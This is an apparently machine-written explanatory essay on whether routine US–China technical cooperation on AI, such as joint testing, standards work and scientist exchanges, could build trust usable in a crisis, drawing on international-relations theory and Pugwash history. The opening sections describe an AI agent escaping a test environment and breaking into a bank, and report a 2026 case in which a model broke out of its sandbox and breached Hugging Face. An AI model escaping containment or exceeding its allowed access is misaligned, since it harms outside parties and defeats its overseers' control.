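# Routine technical cooperation on AI as a foundation for crisis-time trust between rival states

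## What would routine technical cooperation on AI between rivals be for?

Technical cooperation between states means specialists from two or more countries working together on tasks such as testing, measurement, standards or safety procedures. Rival states did a good deal of it during the Cold War. Some researchers and policy specialists now want the United States and China to do it on artificial intelligence (AI), since companies in those two countries build the most powerful models. They argue that a safer model in either country is good for both. They also argue, though this is much harder to establish, that people who have worked together in calm times could help their governments through a crisis.

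Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese bank's payment system. Card payments fail across several provinces. Within a few hours, investigators in Beijing trace the intrusion to servers in the United States, but they can trace it no further. Their superiors need to know before morning whether a company has lost control of an experiment or the American government has begun an attack. An accident calls for a phone call and later a claim for compensation, while an attack may call for a counter-attack. American officials would face the same problem if the agent had escaped from a Chinese company and broken into an American bank.

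Something close to this happened in July 2026, although between two companies with no quarrel. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached some of its systems. It did not know which model the agent ran on. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model with its safeguards off when the model broke out of its closed test environment and then into Hugging Face. The two companies went on to clean up together despite the five days between their announcements, but two nuclear-armed governments might not wait that long.

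Another episode in 2026 came closer to the use of force. US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an analyst, with the help of AI, had reported that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this account to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. If they had missed it, Beijing would have seen Americans board the ship without knowing that the analyst had relied on a chatbot.

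Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that "a malfunctioning system could be interpreted as a coordinated attack." Xiao adds that AI systems act so fast that there is less time to work out which it was. The proposal is that contacts from ordinary work would help officials use that time well. In the case of the bank, someone in Beijing would turn to a Chinese engineer who had spent two years testing models alongside an American counterpart. The engineer would call that counterpart with a narrow question about whether an American company had lost control of an agent the night before, and which addresses the agent was working from.

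### What ordinary work might leave behind

That call can help only if the earlier work left something still in place that night, such as people who know whom to call, terms that both sides understand the same way, and tested procedures.

Communicating in an AI crisis takes the right people as well as a telephone line. China and the United States already have a Beijing–Washington hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, but Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, find both badly suited to AI. The lines lack specialists who could describe what a model is doing or judge how serious that is, and a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice. An engineer who has run tests with foreign colleagues knows which of them can read the logs.

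Shared terms matter because a message can mislead if the two sides define its words differently. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, but the two governments have published no common definition. Elmgren and Koh would count only discrete events that endanger life or property and demand an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in might well not meet that definition, though many people would call it an incident. If Washington uses a narrow definition while Beijing expects a wide one, Washington will look like it is hiding events that it honestly didn't think it had to report.

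A procedure settles who calls, how soon, what the message must contain and what the other side does on receiving it. Writing this down is easier than making it work. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep a channel "operationally warm", and Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises built around system failures and misreadings. Both suggestions assume that people discover the gaps in a procedure by using it. A rehearsed procedure can also outlast the people who wrote it, whereas a personal contact is lost when the engineer changes jobs.

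These measures may not need routine cooperation. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, on very similar measures, namely designated points of contact, protocols for classifying incidents, and emergency communication procedures. Sun argues that the two governments could set these up without first establishing strategic trust, because they share vulnerabilities. If officials can appoint contacts and sign a glossary, years of joint testing seem a slow way to get the same result. But routine work could add practice. Without it, officials may have to rely on a contact nobody has ever called, and may discover during an emergency that they read the glossary differently.

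### What a crisis would ask for

Officials dealing with the bank might want the American counterpart to carry a message, to make it believed, or to make a government hold back. These are very different requests, each harder than the last.

Rivals have sometimes failed even to get a message through in a crisis. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the Hainan Island air collision in 2001. An engineer who has the number of a colleague in the rival state may get through when an official line does not, if the colleague dares to answer.

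Making contact does little to establish what happened, because a government that had attacked the bank on purpose would also say it was an accident. The American engineer's good character doesn't settle the question either. The engineer may be sincere and wrong, since nobody running a secret operation would tell the people who test models. Things the Chinese side can check for itself would be more useful, such as logs, the addresses the agent was using, and a command that stops it. A colleague from past work helps by knowing which of these to ask for and by reading them quickly.

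Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, draws a related distinction between confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks and confidence in its intentions. In Sheehan's view, talks between specialists can build the former. An American who hears that China takes some danger "very seriously" cannot accept this on faith, but over several meetings it often becomes clear whether China is doing serious work on it. That seems right, but such knowledge may not always calm a crisis. Chinese engineers would find a story about an escaped agent easy to believe if they had learned that the American company involved was careless about containment, but harder to believe if they had learned that its containment was excellent.

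Political leaders decide whether to hold back, and they may retaliate even if they accept that the damage was accidental, because it was large or the public is furious. They may also refuse contact on purpose. China left the defence line unused during the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and again during the balloon incident of 2023. Elmgren and Koh describe the line as effectively unusable in the Pelosi case, as part of a wider signal of displeasure. Better staffing of the line would not have changed that. Restraint can also have a different source, as in the affair of the Chinese ship, when officials caught a mistake in their own side's intelligence.

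A case in which scientists passed a message between rivals is evidence only that scientists can carry messages. Crediting them with making the message believed would take evidence that an official changed an estimate because of what they said. Crediting them with restraining a government would take evidence that it would otherwise have made a different decision. Even the delivery counts for less if an embassy was delivering the same message that afternoon.

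### Tracks, back channels and confidence-building measures

Diplomats classify contacts between rivals by who takes part. Track I means talks between officials, such as the meeting on AI that American and Chinese delegations held in Geneva in May 2024. Track II means talks between private experts only. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a Track II trip they made to China in spring 2026, "not as government representatives", to make the American case on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts.

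Private experts can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot make commitments for their governments. Sheehan would leave the less sensitive subjects to unofficial (Track II) talks and take the rest to the government dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, puts more weight on the official track. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan told a panel it matters to have a "green light from the top in China".

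A back channel is a way for governments to exchange messages outside their normal diplomatic contacts. A Track II meeting can become one, but only if someone in each government decides to use it, so trust between two professors is not enough if neither can reach a minister.

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as notification or observation, meant to reduce misreading without limiting capabilities. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for notifying each other of AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and it comes with no enforcement or verification. This makes such measures easier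 to agree on but also easy to ignore.

### The work itself

The proposals for AI are joint testing, standards work and scientist exchange. In joint testing, teams from several states use an agreed method to evaluate the same AI model or separate ones. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting with how to test for extreme risks, including how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Singer says neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge it feeds into models in fields like biology.

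The limits are there because learning to test for a dangerous ability can come close to learning to build it. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The effects of real techniques are not known that precisely, so the specialists would have to argue about them case by case or discuss testing only in general terms.

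Standards work, which means agreeing on terms, measurements and methods, attracts people who expect little from more ambitious schemes. According to China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the same Brookings panel that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need, and that standards, principles and guidelines are a more realistic subject.

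Scientist exchange covers research visits, conferences and shared papers. It has the longest history in AI of the three kinds of cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, recalls that researchers from both countries regularly met at the same conferences in the early years of deep learning, the technique behind current models, and credits those meetings with early agreement on principles such as meaningful human control. This example only partly supports the proposal, because the contacts may have produced shared language but did not prevent the distrust that takes up most of Xiao's essay.

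### Backers and doubters

The idea has supporters in both countries, and several of them are also its more careful critics. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking". Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for a way to define urgent safety concerns and for sharing AI research. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want "ongoing ties between specialized technical experts" in government agencies, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. Xiao expects technical exchanges to "build familiarity between experts" and, with time, a minimal level of trust. But Sheehan, who favours the exchanges, calls trust between the superpowers "both unrealistic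 and unnecessary". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants reciprocal exchange on incident reporting and test methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that a notification system is easily within reach, and that the question is whether the two governments would use it effectively. Xiao raised the most basic doubt two months before writing the more hopeful essay, saying that Chinese diplomatic culture more commonly treats trust as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct". If that is accurate, the proposal has the order wrong for China, because it relies on cooperation to build trust.

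## Why would routine work produce trust that can be used in an emergency?

The best-known case for starting with cooperation and letting trust follow, an order that Xiao thinks runs against Chinese diplomatic habit, is David Mitrany's pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943). Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, considered how to organise the world after the war. He doubted that governments would sign away their sovereignty in a single document to form a world federation, but thought they might hand over jobs that no country could do well alone, such as running railways, shipping and aviation. Functionalism, the theory that grew out of the pamphlet, holds that cooperation on practical tasks builds habits and institutions that make political cooperation easier.

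### From shared tasks to politics

Mitrany imagined specialists from several countries setting up an agency for a single task, with only the powers that task needs. If the agency does the job well, people come to rely on it, and governments create more agencies for other tasks. After many years, so much of daily life runs through these agencies that a war would cut citizens off from services they need, and this dependence keeps the peace. The engineers in the agencies may well come to like one another, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

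The argument that routine work builds trust would fail if the tasks did not stay technical. Countries can deliver each other's letters regardless of who is ahead in an arms race, but testing whether a model can find flaws in bank software also shows its owner how good a weapon it would make. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, finds his theory too rational because it implies that debates among experts can settle political conflicts. The early record was also discouraging. Peter Haas's (1992) *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* reviews studies in which governments guarded their autonomy in technical fields as closely as in security. Governments grew less willing to coordinate as they learned the political drawbacks, and many foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that moved into their areas of responsibility.

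Peter's father, Ernst Haas, had tried to repair the theory a generation earlier in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries put two industries under a common authority. He thought technical success would lead to political change only if somebody stood to gain from that change. Once the six countries had opened their coal and steel markets, firms and unions found that matters outside the agreement, such as rail freight rates, were reducing the benefits. They pressed both the new authority and their own governments for common rules on those matters too. This is spillover, the spread of cooperation from one practical field to another or to politics. Ernst Haas credited the Community with the "power to redirect the loyalties and expectations of political actors."

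Spillover should fail where firms and unions cannot press their own interests against the state, or where there is no common authority for them to press. Chinese firms and unions have little freedom to press their interests in this way, and the United States and China have no common authority. Even in Europe, integration slowed when it reached security, and half a century after the first treaties the member states had a single currency but defence integration still lagged. France and West Germany were also on the same side of the Cold War, so the European case is weak evidence about rivals who might fight each other.

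Neither theory does much to explain trust on the night of the bank attack, because both describe changes that take decades and affect whole societies. At most, they give a reason to expect that two countries with many shared tasks would have more to lose from retaliating.

### Experts whom governments consult

Peter Haas gives specialists a more direct role through epistemic communities, which he defines as networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, tests for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Members of a profession usually don't share the values, and members of an interest group don't share the causal beliefs. Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if the evidence undermines their position, whereas an interest group carries on. American and Chinese engineers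 who had tested models together for two years might not meet this definition. They would probably agree on what counts as a good test, but they might not agree on what their governments should do about the results.

When leaders face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock has disrupted their routines, they turn to specialists for advice. The specialists explain the problem, rule out some options, and may change the leaders' idea of their country's interest. Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats. If the specialists' network crosses borders, several governments get similar advice and their policies converge.

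Scientists can stand by their findings even against their employer's interests. Peter Haas mentions some who did so at a company with a stake in the ozone dispute, although the findings hurt its immediate business. But he also mentions Lysenko, whose politically favoured biology took hold in the Soviet Union. Anyone relying on scientists in a rival state has to guess which case they more closely resemble.

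Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), in the same issue, applies the idea to nuclear weapons. No two states had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience from which to judge what one would be like or how to control it. Adler argues that they relied instead on theories and models developed by a community of American experts, who thereby played a key part in creating an international understanding of arms control. American officials had to accept the ideas before they could spread to Moscow, where their spread depended on people who understood them and had access to the leadership. On this account, the process should fail if the rival state has no such people, or if its leaders have experience of their own against which to judge the theory. AI specialists have less room to shape officials' views than the nuclear strategists had, because officials can already look at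 real incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Peter Haas acknowledges that the distribution of power still constrains what experts can achieve, and that politics tends to decide the outcome when they are divided. Earlier studies of links between officials of different governments found that the links weakened as an issue became more important, which counts against relying on them in an emergency. Even when experts agree, they may not favour cooperation. On international commodity agreements, they concluded that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempts at coordination collapsed.

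Two further limits matter more for the bank. First, Peter Haas describes the information that leaders want from an epistemic community as accounts of how physical or social processes work, and he expressly leaves out guesses about other states' intentions. Experts of this kind could tell Beijing that agents do break out of tests and what the traces look like, but not whether this agent had broken out. The second limit is time. A shock may send leaders to the experts in the following months, but Haas also cites research on crises in which leaders had to make quick decisions about survival. They relied on simplified pictures of the situation and were very slow to correct them.

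So the theory works best if the experts persuade their own officials beforehand. Suppose that Chinese engineers had learned from joint testing how agents escape, and had explained it to their own ministry a year before the attack. An official who heard the word "accident" that night would recognise it as something a Chinese adviser had described, and would not have to rely on an American's word. The trust that matters here is between the official and the adviser, who are on the same side. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one people usually make for scientific exchange.

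It is hard to say how often such things have happened. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that the concept of epistemic communities had hardly developed since the 1992 issue and that most research had focused on groups of scientists. Much of this research consists of single case studies, and scholars have more reason to write about a network that changed a policy than one that met for years and changed nothing.

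### What personal contact changes

The American and Chinese engineers might also come to think better of each other. Psychologists have studied this possibility for decades under the name of contact theory. Gordon Allport proposed in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the people involved have equal status, pursue a common goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of the authorities. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, combined 515 studies containing 713 separate samples and found that people with more contact showed less prejudice. The average correlation was about −0.21, which means that contact was associated with roughly 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. The effect was larger under Allport's conditions, but it also appeared without them, and it usually extended from the people met to their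 group as a whole.

There is good evidence that contact between groups has some effect on prejudice. Some of the correlation between contact and lower prejudice may come from tolerant people seeking contact, but experiments that assign people to contact at random avoid that problem and still tend to find an effect. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green looked for the best of these experiments and found 27 that used random assignment and measured the result after a delay. None of the 27 dealt with racial or ethnic prejudice among adults over 25, the age group that staffs laboratories and ministries.

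There are deeper reasons to doubt that the result carries over to rival states. The studies measure prejudice, and an official in Beijing can like Americans and still think the American government has attacked a bank. The people in the studies mostly speak for themselves, while an engineer in a state laboratory may be under orders. The engineers who have had contact also don't decide whether to retaliate. Joint testing might meet all four of Allport's conditions when relations are good, but the support of the authorities is likely to be the first condition to fail in a crisis. Contact can plausibly make two engineers more willing to call each other and speak plainly. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why their superiors should believe what they report.

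### When a reassuring message should change a decision

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust between states as a belief about what the other side wants, not as liking. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and to trust a state is to think this likely enough to take the risk. Friendly words do little to change the belief, but costly signals can, because a state with hostile aims would be less willing to send them. Kydd attributes the end of the Cold War partly to such signals, in the form of Soviet concessions that a government bent on expansion would not have made.

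The bank attack illustrates the reasoning. Beijing can hold back or retaliate. Washington is either benign, meaning a company has lost control of an agent and the government will show restraint, or hostile, meaning the government ordered the attack and will continue it. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for Beijing.

| | Washington is benign and shows restraint | Washington is hostile and continues |
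|---|---|---|
| Beijing holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Beijing retaliates | 3 | 2 |

Beijing does best if both sides show restraint, and worst if it holds back while the attack goes on. If *p* is the probability that Washington is benign, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and retaliating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when *p* is at least 2/3. If Beijing thinks the two explanations are equally likely, holding back is worth 2 and retaliating is worth 2.5, so it would retaliate even though it prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and sees an even chance that the incident is an accident.

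Now the American engineer calls and says that a company lost control of the agent. How much this should reassure Beijing depends on how much more likely the call is if Washington is benign than if it is hostile. Under Bayes' rule, Beijing multiplies its odds before the call by the ratio of those two likelihoods. It starts at odds of 1 to 1 and needs 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3, to hold back. So the call must be at least twice as likely to come from a benign Washington as from a hostile one. If a benign Washington would make the call 90 percent of the time and a hostile one 30 percent, the ratio is 3 and the probability that Washington is benign rises to 3/4. Holding back is then worth 3 and retaliating 2.75, so Beijing waits.

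But a hostile government could order its scientists to make the same call. If it could always do so, the call would come 90 percent of the time whether or not the government was hostile. The ratio would be 1, the probability would stay at 1/2, and Beijing would retaliate, as it would have without the call. The two engineers' years of friendship would make no difference as long as Beijing believed that the American would obey. A hostile government that hid its intentions from its engineers would get the same result without an order.

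Even partial control over the scientists can stop their call from changing Beijing's decision. If a hostile Washington has a probability *q* of getting its scientists to call as reliably as a benign one's would (90 percent of the time), and they otherwise call 30 percent of the time as before, the overall chance of a call from a hostile Washington is 0.3 + 0.6*q*. For the ratio to reach 2, this chance must be no more than 0.45, so *q* can be at most 1/4. If Beijing thinks *q* is higher than that, the call cannot change its decision.

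A trusted contact also makes silence more alarming. With the original figures of 90 and 30 percent, a benign Washington fails to call 10 percent of the time and a hostile one 70 percent. If no call comes, the probability that Washington is benign drops from 1/2 to 1/8. An engineer who didn't call because he was asleep, or because a lawyer had forbidden it, would therefore make a benign Washington look hostile. Advocates of personal contacts seldom mention this risk, which is a reason for each side to have more than one person who can answer.

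Routine work could help in two ways in this model. It could raise the starting probability before anything goes wrong, but only if it includes things that a hostile state would avoid, such as showing the other side a real weakness in its own safeguards. Polite seminars would not have this effect. Routine work could also help the two sides exchange evidence during a crisis, such as the command that stops the agent. Handing over that command is itself a costly signal, because a government carrying out an attack would be very reluctant to do it.

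Better backups at the bank could achieve the same result without requiring any trust, because an attack that continued while Beijing held back would do less harm. If the value of that outcome rises from 0 to 1, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p*, which equals the value of retaliation when the probability that Washington is benign is only 1/2. Better backups would then encourage restraint as much as a message that doubled the odds that Washington was benign. However, the model favors restraint by assuming that a benign Washington never strikes first. In Kydd's account, benign states may also attack out of fear. If a benign Washington held back only 80 percent of the time, then without the better backups Beijing would need to be at least 83 percent sure that Washington was benign.

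Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, thinks that signals alone cannot build trust. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), he points out that signals have to be interpreted, and that a leader who sees the other side as an implacable enemy will read even a real concession as a trick. In the example, such a leader treats the ratio as 1 whatever Washington does. Wheeler argues that meeting face to face can break this habit. Each leader comes to see that the other is also afraid, they form a bond, and they stop calculating the risk of betrayal each time. They read each other's signals correctly only after this happens. Wheeler's main example of success is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and an example of failure is the leaders of the United States and Iran, who never met.

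Wheeler's theory should fail when leaders do not meet, or when one of them does not control the state. India and Pakistan showed the second problem in 1999. Their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met warmly in Lahore in February, but by May their armies were fighting at Kargil, where Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir. How much Sharif had known of the army's plan is still in dispute. The theory also poses a problem for technical cooperation, because the bond Wheeler describes forms between the people who make the decision. If he is right, a summit helps more in a crisis than years of joint testing, unless some of the testers later rise to high office or have a leader's confidence.

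### Does cooperation cause good relations or follow them?

Realists, who explain the behaviour of states mainly by power and insecurity, doubt that this contact has much effect. John Mearsheimer argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions largely reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On this view, governments permit scientific exchange when relations are good and stop it when they are bad. Cooperation would then be more common in calm periods because calm allows it, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the cooperation produced the calm. Xiao's remark that Chinese diplomats treat trust as a precondition fits this view well, as does the finding that links between officials weaken as an issue becomes important.

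A functionalist can accept that governments decide when cooperation starts and stops, and still argue that some of its effects last after it ends. Peter Haas argues that once experts have helped to build institutions, patterns of cooperation may persist even after the balance of power that first supported them has gone. For some time after the meetings stop, engineers remember what they learned about the other side's methods, and ministries keep their procedures. Good relations may therefore be needed to start the work, but not for its effects to continue.

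Realists and functionalists both expect plenty of contact and few crises while relations are good, so a calm decade cannot settle the argument between them. A downturn can provide better evidence. Realists would expect the contacts to disappear, or to survive only where they are too harmless to be worth cutting, while functionalists would expect some to survive and to affect what governments do. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence for the functionalists, who also need a record of a contact changing what an official believed or decided.

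To look for this effect, Peter Haas recommends that researchers identify the members of a network and their beliefs, trace what they did, and work out which other outcomes were possible. Researchers should also compare countries where the network was active with countries where it was not, and examine policy before, during and after that activity. Comparing countries is difficult with only two superpowers, but researchers can compare fields instead. The same two governments may have worked together for ten years on one kind of hazard and hardly at all on another. If they then handle an emergency much better in the first field, the general state of their relations cannot explain the difference, since it was the same in both.

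Even that comparison is flawed, because governments choose to cooperate in the fields where emergencies are easiest to handle. The most convincing cases would be those where cooperation began or ended for reasons unrelated to politics, such as an accident that forced two countries to share data or a grant that ran out. If countries handled emergencies just as well after contacts had lapsed for such reasons, the evidence would favor the realists.

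## Have scientists carried messages between rivals in past crises?

Peter Haas advises tracing what a network's members actually did, which is easiest for the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They began with a manifesto that Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, drafted in 1955 to warn of the hydrogen bomb. Albert Einstein signed it just before he died, and he and the other signatories, eleven in all, called on scientists to meet. Cyrus Eaton, a businessman, offered to pay if they met at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and 22 scientists from ten countries went there in July 1957. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project and who ran Pugwash until 1973. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls that the organisers thought the meeting would more likely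 than not break up in disagreement. It didn't, and Rotblat attributes much of this to most participants being physicists who had read each other's papers and trusted each other's scientific integrity. Several of them had worked on the American bomb project, but the Western and Soviet scientists had not worked on a shared task, so Pugwash is better evidence about contact between rivals' scientists than about joint testing or standards work.

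Pugwash has no written constitution, but its practices have been stable. The scientists who attend represent only themselves, and the organisers keep reporters out, especially from the small workshops on urgent political problems.

The scientists took part in a personal capacity, but some were less independent of their governments than others. The Soviet government decided which of the invited scientists could travel, and *Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) reports that they always came with an "interpreter" who monitored their remarks and sometimes changed them. The American side had official ties too. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) reports that members of the US group were at times in close contact with the White House, and that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some government advisers to pursue contacts with Soviet scientists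 through Pugwash.

Rotblat tells a story about working under such control. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat persuaded the committee to refuse, because joining an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West. Topchiev then took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. His formal request had not reflected what he wanted, and he revealed this only to a colleague he trusted.

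### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. British Pugwash, the movement's UK branch, claims that links between American and Soviet members "provided an unofficial channel of communication between governments" during the crisis. A 1989 *Financial Times* passage, reprinted in *pugwash role in cuban missile crisis* (2009), claimed that British members of Pugwash had relayed a message to Moscow offering to withdraw American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba.

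If that is right, scientists carried the bargain that ended the crisis. But neither claim includes the name of a messenger or a recipient in Moscow. Rotblat, then secretary-general, claimed much less in his 1972 history of Pugwash. By his account, he called an emergency meeting of influential American and Soviet scientists and spent several days on the telephone to Washington and Moscow. Both governments quickly gave approval at the highest level for a meeting in London, but the crisis ended before it could take place. Rotblat may have had a reason to be discreet in 1972, since American officials kept the bargain over Turkey secret until the late 1980s. But he didn't mention it in his 2001 article either, long after the secret was out.

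There is much better evidence for another route, through Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general. On the evening of 27 October he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Dobrynin cabled this home, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The columnist Walter Lippmann had already proposed such a swap in print on 25 October, and Khrushchev had publicly demanded it a few hours before Kennedy and Dobrynin met. Robert Kennedy added the president's assurance, which no scientist could have given.

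Another contact shows what can happen without such authority. On 26 October John Scali, a television reporter, met Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer in Washington, and came back with what looked like an offer from Khrushchev to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. According to *Using KGB Documents* (Fursenko and Naftali, 1995), scholars generally assumed until 1989 that Feklisov was acting for the Kremlin. But Feklisov later said that the proposal had come from Scali, and Soviet files indicate that Feklisov's report arrived too late to influence the letter Khrushchev sent that day. American officials had therefore interpreted the letter in light of an offer Khrushchev had never authorised. This did little harm, because the letter suggested much the same bargain. Two engineers on the telephone could make the same mistake if one mentioned an idea and the other reported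 it as an offer.

Russell, the best-known person connected with Pugwash, appealed to Kennedy and Khrushchev by telegram, and his fame got him a reply from both. Khrushchev answered with a letter. Kennedy (1962) thought Russell had taken sides, and complained in *your attention might well be directed to the burglars* that he criticised the United States without mentioning the secret Soviet missiles.

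### Vietnam, 1967

The best-documented case began at a small Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, where participants from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France discussed the Middle East and Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the US government on the Vietnam War, attended. He and Herbert Marcovich, a French scientist at the Pasteur Institute, agreed that Marcovich should go to Hanoi and ask on what terms North Vietnam would negotiate. The Soviet participant endorsed the plan. Marcovich travelled with Raymond Aubrac, an official of the UN's food agency, because Ho Chi Minh, the president of North Vietnam, had stayed at Aubrac's home in 1946. American officials later code-named the contact PENNSYLVANIA. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4* (2011), a volume of the US Defense Department's once-secret history of the war, reproduces many of the documents.

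In Hanoi that July they saw Ho once and the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, twice. Dong told them that they owed their visas to Aubrac's reputation, so they got in through an old friendship, and a scientific connection might not have been enough. Marcovich suggested, as a private idea, that the United States stop bombing the North in return for an assurance that Hanoi would not use the pause to send more supplies south. Dong replied that North Vietnam could not negotiate under bombing, but would accept an undeclared halt, and that talks could then begin without delay. He also accepted that some American troops would stay until the end of a political settlement. Over lunch the health minister, who had sat in on the meeting, told the visitors that this proposal ought to be discussed officially.

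Kissinger questioned the two men within hours of their return and passed his notes to Washington. According to Robert Brigham's *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*, President Lyndon Johnson had dismissed the contact as another blind alley until Defense Secretary Robert McNamara changed his mind. On 11 August Johnson approved a message. The United States would stop the bombing if this led promptly to productive discussions, and would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. Kissinger explained that taking advantage meant any increase in the movement of men and supplies into the South. When he delivered the message in Paris on 17 August, Marcovich and Aubrac objected that "if" sounded too much like a condition. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting confirms that Washington accepted their substitute, "with the understanding that".

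Washington promised to restrict bombing near Hanoi for ten days from 24 August, to protect the two men on a second trip and as a token of good will. But American aircraft attacked the city heavily on 21, 22 and 23 August. Brigham counts more than 200 sorties against North Vietnam on the day the two men were due to leave, more than on any previous day of the war. Hanoi had turned down their first visa application on 21 August, so the two men gave the message to Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, on 25 August. Hanoi refused their second application on 31 August because of the bombing.

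Kissinger's explanation, which Marcovich read out to Bo in September, was that very few officials knew of the contact, so it was hard to reverse earlier bombing decisions without revealing it. This may be partly true, since the people who plan air raids are not told about a secret channel. But Johnson knew, and Brigham points out that he approved an escalation of the bombing on 18 August, the day after Kissinger handed over the message.

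Bo doesn't seem to have doubted the messengers. On 9 September he said his government accepted the message as "absolutely authentic". When Marcovich offered to bring Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet scientist and Pugwash member, to Paris to vouch for the mission, Bo saw no need. Two days later Bo delivered Hanoi's reply, which rejected the proposal as an ultimatum because it had arrived after heavier attacks and under the threat of more. On 16 September he told the two Frenchmen, "We trust you and you trust Kissinger." But he would not meet Kissinger, because of the same access to Johnson that made Kissinger's messages worth having. Bo said he could see private Americans as he liked, but needed Hanoi's permission to meet anyone who reported to the American government.

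The contact lapsed in October without leading to negotiations. The Defense Department's historians found that the participants had handled the exchanges very carefully and accurately, even though both Frenchmen plainly wanted the bombing to stop. They also found that the contact had achieved little beyond a clearer statement of what "no advantage" meant, which later American rewordings made unclear again. North Vietnam's one concrete gain was that Washington extended the restriction on bombing near Hanoi past the original ten days. The restriction was still in force in mid-September, although American planes kept bombing the port of Haiphong.

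The message might well have reached Hanoi without scientists. *Memorandum for the Record* (Cooper, 1967), written by a State Department official who worked with Kissinger on the contact, gives instructions for a Norwegian ambassador named Algard to take the same message to Hanoi, whether the Frenchmen delivered theirs there or in Paris. The Defense Department's historians thought Algard's exchanges with the North Vietnamese were probably the most reliable of all, partly because he took careful notes.

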